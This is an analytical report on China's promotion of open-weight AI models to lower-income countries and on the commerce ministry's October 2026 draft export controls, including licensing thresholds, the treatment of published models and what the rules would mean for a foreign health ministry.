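# China's offer of open AI models to developing countries and its proposed export restrictions

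## Open models and China's offer to lower-income countries

China's government presents Chinese AI models as a development tool for lower-income countries. Anyone can download many of these models for free, run them on their own computers and change them. Chinese officials described the models as a development tool at a United Nations summit in Geneva that opened on 7 July 2026, and President Xi Jinping made the same case in Shanghai on 17 July. On the day the summit opened, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators had met large technology companies to discuss limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

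China offers its AI models to the world as a development tool, but it has also proposed restricting their export. In *China wants the world to use its AI*, an opinion piece for Singapore's Straits Times, Tan (2026) saw China's aim of keeping the most valuable technology under control as competing with its aim of making Chinese technology indispensable to everyone else. How much these aims conflict depends a good deal on how a country obtains a model.

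### Weights, open models and closed models

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model produces for any given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. A model is open-weight if anyone may download, use and modify its weights, and closed if the developer keeps them private.

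Suppose a health ministry wants a chatbot that answers questions from nurses in rural clinics. With a closed model, the ministry in effect rents access. Its software sends each question over the internet to the provider's servers and receives the answer through an application programming interface (API). The provider usually charges by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. The ministry needs no special hardware and few specialists. But the provider receives whatever the nurses type about their patients, sets the price, and can end the service, either by choice or because its government orders it to.

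With an open-weight model, the ministry can instead download the weights and run them on servers it controls. It then pays for machines, electricity and engineers rather than paying the developer a fee per token. Its engineers can train the model further on national treatment guidelines or a local language. The developer has no practical way to take back the weights once the ministry has downloaded them, though it can decline to publish the next version.

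As a middle course, the ministry could use an open-weight model that another company hosts. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models, gives the example of Huawei, which has marketed models from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa. The researchers caution that a country using an open model on a foreign firm's cloud still has to worry about long-term dependence.

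Size also limits who can use an open model. A ministry may be free to download one of the largest models but lack the computers to run it. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, a model with about one billion parameters can run on a smartphone, while flagship models with 235 billion or even a trillion need powerful computers. Flagship models have grown since then. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, an Associated Press report (Ng and Chan, 2026), puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion.

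Chinese officials nearly always call these models "open source", but strictly speaking, an open-source model comes with its code and training data as well as its weights, as Lim and Wen (2026) explain in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*. Few developers anywhere release all three. With the weights alone, the health ministry can adapt its chatbot, but it cannot check which medical texts the model learned from or rebuild the model from scratch.

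Wang Jian, one of the offer's most prominent advocates, founded the cloud computing business of the technology company Alibaba and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute. In China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026), he conceded that "open weights" is the more accurate name. He argued that opening weights is also more generous, because it shares the computing power and electricity that went into training, whereas opening code shares mainly a programmer's intellectual effort. This is probably the clearest case for calling a model a development tool, since a poor country receives the product of a training run that it could not have paid for. But each new model takes another training run, and poor countries benefit only if somebody in China decides again to give the result away.

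### The offer in Geneva and Shanghai

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications standards, hosted the AI for Good summit from 7 to 10 July 2026. More than 12,000 participants from 177 countries attended that week's events, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). On the opening day, the Chinese government held its own panel, where Yu Xiaohui, the president of a Chinese government think tank, said, "Open source is good for all countries and all groups and all people." Officials from Russia, Pakistan, Zambia and the Maldives also spoke, according to *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026) by the American news outlet Semafor.

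Wang Jian was also in Geneva, where he spoke to ministers under the banner of the Group of Friends of Global Governance, a Chinese-led alliance. Wang told Semafor that AI, like energy, is a "resource" for other countries, and that "having a choice for the rest of the world is very important."

*AI for Good Summit in Geneva, Switzerland*, an attendee's account (Richardson, 2026), describes a Chinese ambition to make AI as accessible as "pen and paper". Speakers from Kazakhstan and Pakistan praised China's support for open-source AI. Zambia's representative asked for capacity centres, access to data, responsible technology transfer, representation in governance, practical projects tied to the UN's development goals, and financing. Downloadable models would partly meet the request for technology transfer but would do much less for the other five.

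On 8 July the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose founders include Alibaba and Tencent, ran a workshop on open source alongside the summit. According to an account in China Daily (2026), participants agreed that open-source technology lowers barriers to innovation and gives developing countries and smaller firms a fair chance to take part.

Semafor described the "implicit pitch" as a contrast with American AI, which it characterized as restrictive and expensive. Neither Yu nor Wang mentioned American models in the remarks it quoted, but Semafor's reading is fair. Meinhardt and colleagues had already observed in December 2025 that the Chinese government set its open approach in "implicit but clear contrast" to American export controls and closed models. Lim and Wen report that Chinese state media are more direct and accuse Washington of trying to build an "AI Iron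 Curtain".

Xi opened the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech on 17 July, his first time attending the event. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and warned against "new historical injustice in AI". The phrase "open source" occurs once in the official English text, and Xi did not say which models China would keep open or for how long.

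The passage on security bears more directly on export restrictions. Xi first asked for laws, technical monitoring and early-warning systems to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. He then said countries should together oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. Xi named no country, but Ng and Chan recognised a longstanding Chinese complaint and reported it in the context of American curbs on China's access to advanced technology. A Chinese official who wanted to keep a dangerous model at home could cite Xi's call for safeguards, while a foreign government that lost access to the model could cite his objection to overstretching national security.

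Specialists in Chinese technology policy saw the speech as a renewed but limited commitment to open models. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of short commentaries, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China gave two reasons why observers had begun to doubt that Chinese companies could keep releasing their models. Rising training costs make closed models more tempting as a source of revenue, and stronger models are riskier to release. Schaefer concluded that China "isn't ready to walk away from open source just yet", but also expected stricter rules on what Chinese developers may release.

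During the conference, government departments led by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, also issued an action plan. It calls for "broader sharing of open-source AI ecosystems" and more inclusive computing services, according to a summary from China's State Council (2026). CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026) reports that Xi proposed an open-source AI community in September at the summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies.

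However, the government mostly does not make the models it is offering. Companies train them and decide whether to publish the weights. Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and that Chinese developers hope free models will attract users who later pay for other products. Beijing can encourage or forbid such releases, but it has less power to keep them coming if companies stop seeing a benefit.

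### Four promises

Officials tend to group several promises together as "openness", but a limit on exporting models would not affect them all in the same way.

China's offer includes the promise of a low price. A country pays nothing for the weights, and the phrase "pen and paper" suggests that using AI should cost almost nothing too. Ng and Chan write that people across the developing world see Chinese models as often more affordable than American ones. But running the models requires servers, which may cost a health ministry more than the download. Richardson reports that Kenyan officials in Geneva said Africa had not fully embraced AI in health because it lacked the infrastructure, and that principles alone did not reach clinics "at the last mile".

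Freedom to modify a model depends on its licence as well as on access to its files. In 2024 Alibaba limited some versions of its Qwen 2.5 model to research, so a ministry could have studied them but not built a public service on them. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in 2025 under a standard licence that permits broad use, modification and redistribution, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe a general move among Chinese developers towards such terms. This freedom extends to political content, since users of open weights can change a model's content restrictions, as the China analyst Samm Sacks, cited by Semafor, has pointed out.

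The third promise is that no one can withdraw access, though no Chinese official appears to have put it in those words. The nearest official statement is from Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, who said on 6 July that countries have the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). Wang's remark about having a choice makes a similar point, and both carried more weight a month after Washington abruptly cut off foreign users of Anthropic's most advanced models. The promise rests more on a technical fact than on a diplomatic commitment, since a downloaded copy keeps working whatever its developer or any government later decides. But that protects only models already published. A ministry that expects to replace its chatbot's model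 every year or two also needs some confidence about future releases, which the official statements don't address. Meinhardt and colleagues thought it "by no means guaranteed" that Beijing would keep supporting open-weight development, and wrote that a national security threat, among other things, could lead it to tighten controls quickly.

Help with skills is the last of the four and the only one Xi quantified, with 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes for developing countries over five years. The stated aim is to help partners develop their own technology as well as use Chinese products. The World Internet Conference (2026) carried a statement that China helps its partners "leapfrog from technology importers to independent innovators".

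Export limits on models would not affect the training places. They would affect the price of models, whether users can modify them, and whether access can be withdrawn, which are close to what users care about. Munga (2026) argues in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that developers there pick a model mainly for practical reasons: what it costs, whether they can get it and how much control it gives them.

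### Semafor's claim

In a news brief of 9 July 2026, Semafor summarised the Reuters report and noted that officials had also discussed curbing foreign access to Chinese open-source models. Semafor wrote that this "could also undermine Beijing's pitch" that the models can serve poorer countries as "a development tool", in contrast to American models, which cost more and come with tighter limits.

Semafor's brief makes this claim in a single sentence, hedged with "could", and gives no argument for it. The claim covers only curbs on open models, although the talks Reuters described also covered closed ones. The pitch it calls vulnerable is in Semafor's own words, from its coverage in Geneva the day before. When Semafor published the brief, there was no rule to examine, only a report that officials and companies had talked.

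On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry published draft export rules that differ from what the July reports had suggested. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry said most AI technologies would remain freely exportable and promised simpler licensing for open-source releases.

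## What China's proposed rules would restrict

One proposal circulating in July 2026 would have kept China's most capable models inside the country. The draft the commerce ministry published in October is less restrictive for open models. Developers would need a licence to release the largest and best of them, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically. The draft is stricter for closed models that foreign customers want to run on their own machines.

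### From the July reports to the October draft

Reuters first reported the talks on 7 July, in an article that Singapore's Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). According to three people familiar with them, the talks took place over the previous month and also covered models not yet released. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and officials from the National Development and Reform Commission attended. The companies involved included Alibaba, TikTok's parent ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai.

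Two of the sources said the limits under discussion covered both closed models and more open ones. One source also described ideas beyond export limits, such as making the theft or leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. Officials had not settled the scope of the limits, which might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether or when they would take effect.

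Reuters could not find out how the restrictions might work, so it pointed to a roundtable in May where Chinese legal experts had discussed how to regulate open-source AI. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The participants proposed three tiers: developers of basic open-source tools would make a simple filing, more advanced technologies would go through a security review, and the state would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or confine them to domestic use. The proposal was unofficial, as Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) notes, but it was the only detailed scheme made public by that summer.

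On 21 July the Financial Times reported on further talks, which focused more on ownership and training data. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the commerce ministry was asking AI companies and chipmakers how to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's advanced technology and leading start-ups. It also spoke with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about limiting transfers of key training data. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, the measures could be added to China's technology export catalogue in its next revision, and companies had reportedly warned regulators about tighter controls.

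The concern about acquisitions arose from the recent case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities ordered the companies to undo the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. In the Chinese magazine article *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, Rong (2026) argues that the case did much to push Beijing towards formal export rules for AI.

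In mid-August, Webster (2026) judged in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance open models against security. But government departments had already begun preparing the draft in the first half of the year, according to *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*, a 22 October post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The departments also consulted leading companies. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part said that some of the AI entries kept changing to follow the industry, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' suggestions.

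The meetings that Reuters and the Financial Times described were therefore probably consultations on earlier versions of the October draft. If so, companies may have persuaded the ministry to drop some of what the press reported in July. Alternatively, the harsher ideas may never have been more than options.

### How the export catalogue works

The draft would revise the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the commerce and science ministries have jointly issued since 2001. According to the commerce ministry's explanation of the previous revision, translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025), a technology export is any transfer of technology from inside China to a place outside it through trade, investment or technical cooperation. Nobody may export prohibited technologies,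 and companies need a licence to export restricted ones. Companies can export any other technology without a licence, but they must register the contract.

The catalogue mostly covers industrial know-how. In the 2025 revision, for instance, the ministries restricted methods of making battery cathode materials and removed a ban on exporting traditional Chinese architectural techniques. The controls apply to know-how, not products, so a company can ship batteries abroad without a licence even if it needs one to teach a foreign partner how to make them. Yuyuan Tantian applies the same distinction to AI, treating a model's weights as the technology and the answers that foreign users get from the model as closer to a product.

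In Announcement No. 48, the October draft, the ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. The AI entries cover large models, agents, chips, computing clusters and information processing.

### Which models would need a licence

A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three tests. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the draft's annex, gives them as follows:

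- training took at least 10^26 operations (FLOP);
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability has reached a "globally leading level", which the annex defines as a place in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The restriction would apply to a model's weights, source code and other core parts, according to *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's coverage.

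The computing test probably matters least for Chinese open models. Under a common rule of thumb, the number of operations in a training run is about six times the number of active parameters (those used for a given token) times the number of training tokens. For each token, an active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. Many large models now have a "mixture of experts" design, which divides the model into many parts and uses only a few for each token, so the active parameters can be a small fraction of the total.

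Take a model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. The number of tokens is realistic: SEA-LION v4, a Singaporean model built on Alibaba's Qwen, had 36 trillion tokens of pre-training, according to People's Daily's *Chinese Large Models Lead the Global Open-Source Ecosystem* (2026). The estimate is then

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

or 9% of the limit. To reach 10^26 operations, the developer would have to train the same model on about 330 trillion tokens. Yet if the model uses only one parameter in 40 for each token, it has 2 trillion parameters in total and needs a licence because of its size. The rule of thumb leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which can add a good deal of computation. Even so, those stages would have to multiply the total elevenfold before this model reached the computing limit.

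Size is also the easiest thing for officials to check, since anyone with the weights can count them. To verify the amount of computation, officials would need the developer's records.

The ranking test depends on how a model compares with its competitors. However good models become, a given top ten has only ten places, and American models take some of them. A Chinese model might need a licence in March but not in September, if competitors had overtaken it by then. The test can also cover models below the size limit, such as Rong's example of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the global top ten. Companies may find this test the hardest to apply, because a model can easily rank eighth on one public leaderboard and fifteenth on another.

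The two numerical limits are fixed, so they will cover more models every year unless the ministry raises them. The ministry has promised to adjust the catalogue as technology develops and to remove whatever is no longer advanced. If it does so slowly, a rule written for a few of today's largest models could eventually cover fairly ordinary ones.

The draft names no models. Stan, citing Bloomberg and the Associated Press, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max among the models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Rong adds ERNIE 5.0, a closed model from the search company Baidu.

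### Data, agents and cyber tools

Some models would face controls because of their training data. China's Data Security Law grades data by the harm its misuse could do to national security and the public interest. "Core data" is the most protected grade, and "important data" comes next. The ministries would prohibit the export of large models trained on core data and offered as a service, and would require a licence for models trained on important data. Yuyuan Tantian stresses that these rules would apply to small models as well as large ones.

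The proposed rules could affect the kind of model a poorer country might want. If Chinese regulators classed a large set of hospital records as "important data", a compact medical model trained on those records could need an export licence, even if a clinic could run it on a laptop.

The draft also covers agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks over many steps. Rong sets out several performance tests, and meeting any one would make an agent technology restricted. One covers planning software that can divide a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and has 90% success on the steps. Another covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together, subject to conditions on speed and consistency. A third covers software that can use at least 200 outside tools and chooses the right one at least 90% of the time. A developer that publishes an agent with a small open model would therefore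 have to check both against the rules.

The ministries would prohibit exporting agents at this level of performance if their main use is in critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. They would also prohibit exporting technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities.

General-purpose models are increasingly able to write malware and find vulnerabilities, but these entries leave it unclear whether such models would count as prohibited cyber technologies. The ministry's spokesperson did not clarify this in CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026), the full text of the ministry's Q&A on the draft. A narrow reading that covers only specialised tools seems more likely, since a broad one could prohibit many of the models that the ministry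 says it wants companies to share. But the cyber entries might help officials who wanted to stop a particular release.

Apart from the cyber entries, the draft has no equivalent of the top tier that the legal experts proposed in May. Developers could still export very large or very capable general models, but they would need a licence. The proposed bans on models and agents depend on whether they involve sensitive data or uses.

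### Published models, new releases and online use

The ministry treats openness in three different ways, and news reports have sometimes run them together.

The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through an open-source release or an academic paper. Rong concludes that the published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro would therefore face no real restriction. The exemption would not cover ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu has kept it closed.

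A new open model above the test thresholds would be a restricted export, but it would qualify for what the spokesperson called "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures". The stated aim is to let companies "basically" export as soon as they report. Stan's summary of the draft described open-source technology as exempt, but that is true only of what developers have already published. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 AI, Biomedicine and Solar Technologies* (2026) correctly reports that models already open are out of scope and future ones would get an automatic licence.

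An exempt developer can publish whenever it likes, but one that needs even an automatic licence must first tell the ministry what it plans to release, which gives officials a chance to object. The ministry has named no grounds for refusal, and the word "automatic" suggests that it expects to approve nearly everything. How this works in practice will depend on the licensing procedure, which the ministry has not yet published. Yuyuan Tantian reported that people involved in the consultations now care most about whether clearer operating guidance will follow.

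The ministry does not treat online use as a technology export, so Chinese companies could still offer restricted models to foreigners through APIs, websites, apps and subscription software without a licence. The spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology leaves China. When a foreign clinic uses a model on a server in China, for example, the model's weights stay in China.

The ministry does not apply this principle quite consistently, because it also exempts "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device, even though some weights leave China in that case. The term presumably means something like running a reduced version of a model on a phone. The spokesperson gave the assurance about online use only for models in the restricted class, not for models trained on core data, whose export the ministries would prohibit.

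A company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence because the model's weights cross the border. The ministry would grant this licence automatically where it considers the risk fairly controllable, for example when the model runs on the developer's own overseas cloud. Automatic licences would also cover computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards.

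The ministry promised "more convenience and support" to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a China-led intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. This would apply to technology exports that serve capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making within the organisation. The spokesperson did not say whether it means automatic licences, faster decisions or something else.

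### Six cases

The table shows what would happen if the ministries adopted the draft unchanged and the health ministry from the earlier example wanted one of six Chinese models for its clinics.

| Model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| An open model that its developer has already published | Outside the controls, whatever its size |
| A new open model with 8 billion parameters | Free to export, if it is outside the global top ten and its training used no important or core data |
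| A new open model with 2.8 trillion parameters | Restricted, with an automatic licence |
| A closed model above the tests, used through an API | Not a technology export, so no licence |
| The same closed model, installed in the health ministry's data centre | Restricted, with an ordinary licence |
| A model trained on important data | Restricted whatever its size, with a licence needed before the weights leave China |

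For the first four models, little would change for the health ministry. It could still download the published model and the small one. The developer of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model would have to complete some paperwork before release, but the ministry would not. Kimi K3 is the same size and already public, so only its successors would need the paperwork.

The rules would affect the health ministry most if it wanted to run the closed model in its own data centre, perhaps because national law forbids sending patient records abroad. The developer would have to apply to the commerce ministry for a licence, which the ministry could refuse. The developer could avoid most of that uncertainty by running the model on its own cloud outside China, which would qualify for an automatic licence. But a Chinese company would then control the servers that process the patient records, which the health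 ministry may have wanted to avoid. Membership of WAICO might help, depending on what the promised support includes.

Under the draft, a developer could publish its weights to the whole world with an automatic licence but would need an ordinary licence to give the same weights privately to one foreign ministry. The draft makes more sense as a response to Manus than as a safety measure. A private transfer can move valuable technology to a single foreign buyer, while an open release gives no buyer an advantage over Chinese companies. But a dangerous model is surely more dangerous when anyone can download it.

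A model trained on important data is the hardest to classify. If its developer kept the weights in China and sold access through an API, the exclusion for online use would apply. If the developer wanted to publish the weights, it could cite the promise of automatic licences for open-source AI technology, since the spokesperson made no exception for important data. But models can memorise parts of their training data, and users can sometimes extract that data, so it would be surprising if the ministry restricted a model because of its sensitive data and then automatically let the developer publish it.

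### Registration and releases since October

Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology listed in the draft. This requirement, part of the same announcement, applies until the final catalogue takes effect. It covers cases where a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can specify others. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must also register exports that they had begun but not finished by 16 October.

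Registration is not a licence, and the spokesperson described no procedure for turning a company down. The spokesperson said its purposes were to learn about demand for technology exports, improve management and guard against potential risks. Registration also gives the ministry an early list of who is exporting what, which it could use to adjust the final rules.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company listed in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek were the first developers publicly known to have registered. On 22 October, the CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian reported that both had registered and then released models openly and licensed them for use abroad. Token Runner reports that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered under Announcement No. 48 for the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. The only evidence that DeepSeek registered is Yuyuan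 Tantian's post. Neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026).

Both companies had foreign users long before October, although headlines that described them as "cleared" made the registrations sound like a new permission. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, makes this point about DeepSeek. The registrations help clarify the interim rule. MiniMax registered for an open release, even though that is not among the transactions the spokesperson listed. Developers seem to assume, or officials have told them, that publishing weights counts as licensing technology for use abroad.

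The best evidence of how Beijing treats very large open models under the interim rule is the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported on 21 November that Moonshot had recently published the model's full weights, and described it as the largest open model in the world. Since Kimi K3 already had 2.8 trillion parameters, the new model must be well above the draft's size limit. The article doesn't mention a registration or a licence, but People's Daily celebrated the release, which is evidence against the idea that Beijing wants to keep such models at home. The licence requirement has not yet taken effect, so it is unclear whether the automatic licence will work as smoothly.

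Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a final catalogue and no public report of Beijing delaying or refusing an open release under the interim rule. The previous revision took a little over six months, from the ministries' proposal on 2 January 2025 to the final version on 15 July. At roughly the same pace, the AI rules would become final in late April 2027. Until they do, a Chinese developer that wants to publish a model above the proposed limits has to register, but does not yet need the licence that the draft would require.

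## The case that restrictions undercut the offer

The best argument that the draft rules weaken China's offer is that a government building services on Chinese models also depends on future models, and the most capable of those would need the commerce ministry's approval. This could put foreign users off even though the ministry promises to grant licences automatically and Beijing has not publicly blocked any open release since it published the draft.

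### Who holds the view

Semafor made the claim in July, in one hedged sentence. Two weeks later, Il Foglio's *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West’s access* (2026) made it more strongly. The Italian newspaper called open models a diplomatic talking point with the Global South and the "lever" Beijing had used to erode American dominance. It wrote that Beijing was considering removing that lever just when it had proved effective. The article relied on the Financial Times report that officials were asking companies how to limit foreign downloads of model weights.

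Other analysts expected restrictions before the draft appeared. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) concluded in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing was moving towards a system that would confine the most sensitive models to domestic use. On 1 October, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

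The draft drew more cautious reactions. On the day the draft came out, Saillofest (2026), in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA*, asked whether this was the end of large Chinese open-source models. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, saw "a potential shift" in Beijing's embrace of open models, according to a summary published alongside CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The standfirst of Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), said that Beijing "isn’t shutting off the outflow now, but is making clear that it can".

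Thorbecke was mainly worried about start-ups and research institutions, and Il Foglio about Europe. Only Semafor focused on the risk to China's development offer to poorer countries. But their shared argument applies at least as well to a health ministry in a poor country, which has less money to spend on a replacement.

### Why a licence could matter even if nobody is refused

The argument starts with the offer's special advantage, which is that countries keep the model weights they download. Competitors can match a low price, and Semafor noted in the same July brief that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised "aggressive" pricing for the company's first premium model. But a company that sells access to a closed model cannot promise that the access will last, because its government may order it to stop. In February, CNAS (2026) reported that many countries developing AI were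 hedging against the risk that Washington would change the rules, restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. Downloaded weights protect a country against all three.

American open models offer the same protection, however. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, and the chipmaker Nvidia, which gains from the spread of open models because many run on its chips, argues in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* that open weights assure customers they will not be locked into a single provider. China's advantage is that its open models are also among the best. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wrote in September that most of the capable open models were Chinese. China therefore offers models that are nearly as good as the leading American ones and cannot be withdrawn.

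The draft would require a ministry's permission for future models of that kind. Saillofest cites a Bloomberg report that the licence requirement would apply to very large models and those in the global top ten. These are the releases a country might want as replacements for its current model.

Even before October, Beijing could stop a release. Webster writes that the government "certainly has the ability" to do so, through legal or other means. Tan reports that regulations in effect since 1 July also gave it broad powers to block unauthorised transfers of sensitive technology and even unwind completed deals. But licensing would make this power easier to use. Before the draft came out, officials who wanted to stop a release had to find out about it and step in. Developers of the listed technologies must now register first, and under the draft they would also need a licence, which officials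 could delay by not answering.

Foreign users may also get little warning of restrictions. Webster expects officials to curb open releases only if they see security risks that they cannot mitigate and that outweigh the benefits. Because the leading Chinese open models are roughly six months behind the American ones, he thinks officials may count on seeing new dangers in American models first, and then block the next Chinese releases if necessary. This gives Beijing a reason to keep publishing for now, but it also means that a foreign health ministry could be denied next year's Chinese model because of an accident with an American one.

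The last step in the argument is that governments plan years ahead. Downloading a model is quick, but the health ministry also has to buy servers, adapt the model to national guidelines, test it and train nurses to use it. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. The projects cover computing, models and data, so many may not use a Chinese model, but the index gives a rough sense of how many governments are making long-term commitments of this kind.

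Even a small risk adds up over such a period. Suppose the ministry replaces its model every two years, and so needs five new releases over a decade. If the chance that Beijing withholds any given release is 5%, and the ministry treats the five decisions as independent, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%.

At 1% per release, the chance over the decade is only about 5%. Nobody knows the real figure, but a ministry that thought it was near 1% per release could reasonably ignore the risk.

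A ministry that took the risk more seriously would start spending money now to prepare for it. In the summer Gradient Flow advised businesses that depend on Chinese open models to keep a backup provider, avoid building anything that works with only one family of models, and stop assuming that every future release would come with downloadable weights. For a health ministry, this might mean testing its chatbot on two models instead of one. The extra cost makes the Chinese model a little less attractive, even if Beijing approves every release for the next ten years.

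This argument seems sound, but it doesn't show that the effect is large. A well-informed planner knew before October that Beijing could intervene, so should already have allowed for some of the risk. The planner also has to compare that risk with the risk of relying on closed American models, which Washington showed in June that it could cut off abruptly.

### How a released model ages

One objection is that the health ministry's chatbot will keep working whatever export rules China adopts. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

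But the chatbot's model will also go out of date. A copy made in 2026 will run just as well in 2036, but it will lack information about medicines approved after its training ended, or later changes in the recommended treatment for malaria. The ministry can partly fix this by including up-to-date guidelines with each question or by training the model further. These fixes can keep the facts current, but they do much less to improve the model's general ability to reason, understand speech or carry out long tasks.

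The model falls behind its competitors in those abilities. In June Fortune (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 at about the level of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out in February and March. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Hedlin.

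Suppose open models come out every six months and are six months behind the best models when they appear. A ministry that always switches to the newest open model will then be using one that is 6 to 12 months behind. If the releases stop, its model will be 30 months behind two years after the last release. That may not matter much for a chatbot that answers nurses' routine questions. It matters more for a team that uses the model to find security holes in hospital systems, since attackers may be using newer models.

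Other developers could keep improving an abandoned model for a while. Munga reports that Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, holds more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 83,000 of Google's. Most developers of derivatives adapt an existing model to a language or task, which costs far less than training a new one. They could keep Qwen useful for years, but few could afford to train its successor.

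The successor could instead come from another country. The Ugandan developer of Sunflower, a language model for several languages, built it on Qwen 3 but used Google's Gemma for newer work. According to Munga, the smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train, need less computing power to run, fit on phones and can handle speech as well as text, which helps where fewer people can read. The switch shows that developers can change suppliers when a better model comes along, although no Chinese restriction caused it. Munga stresses that developers are choosing "what China offers" rather than China itself.

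This weakens the claim that poorer countries would suffer if Beijing stopped publishing its best models, at least where another open model is good enough. But it supports the claim that stopping would undercut China's offer, because users who can switch easily have little reason to stay with a model family that gets no new releases.

### What Chinese companies told regulators

Some of the people who warned Beijing about restrictions were from the industry it wanted to protect. According to TechRepublic's summary of the Financial Times report, they told regulators that stricter rules could hold back innovation. They also warned that Chinese developers would struggle against foreign rivals if fewer people abroad used their models. Il Foglio reports similar warnings from the companies that the ministry consulted.

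The companies had good reason to worry. Officials were considering a system in which foreigners could use the most advanced models online but not download the weights. The developer or its partners would then have to run the computers that answered every question from abroad. Webster points out that limited access to advanced chips makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve users while also training their next models. With open weights, users supply the computers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that this shifts the cost to the countries that use the models. Open weights were convenient for Beijing because chips were limited, and replacing them with an online service would be expensive for the same reason.

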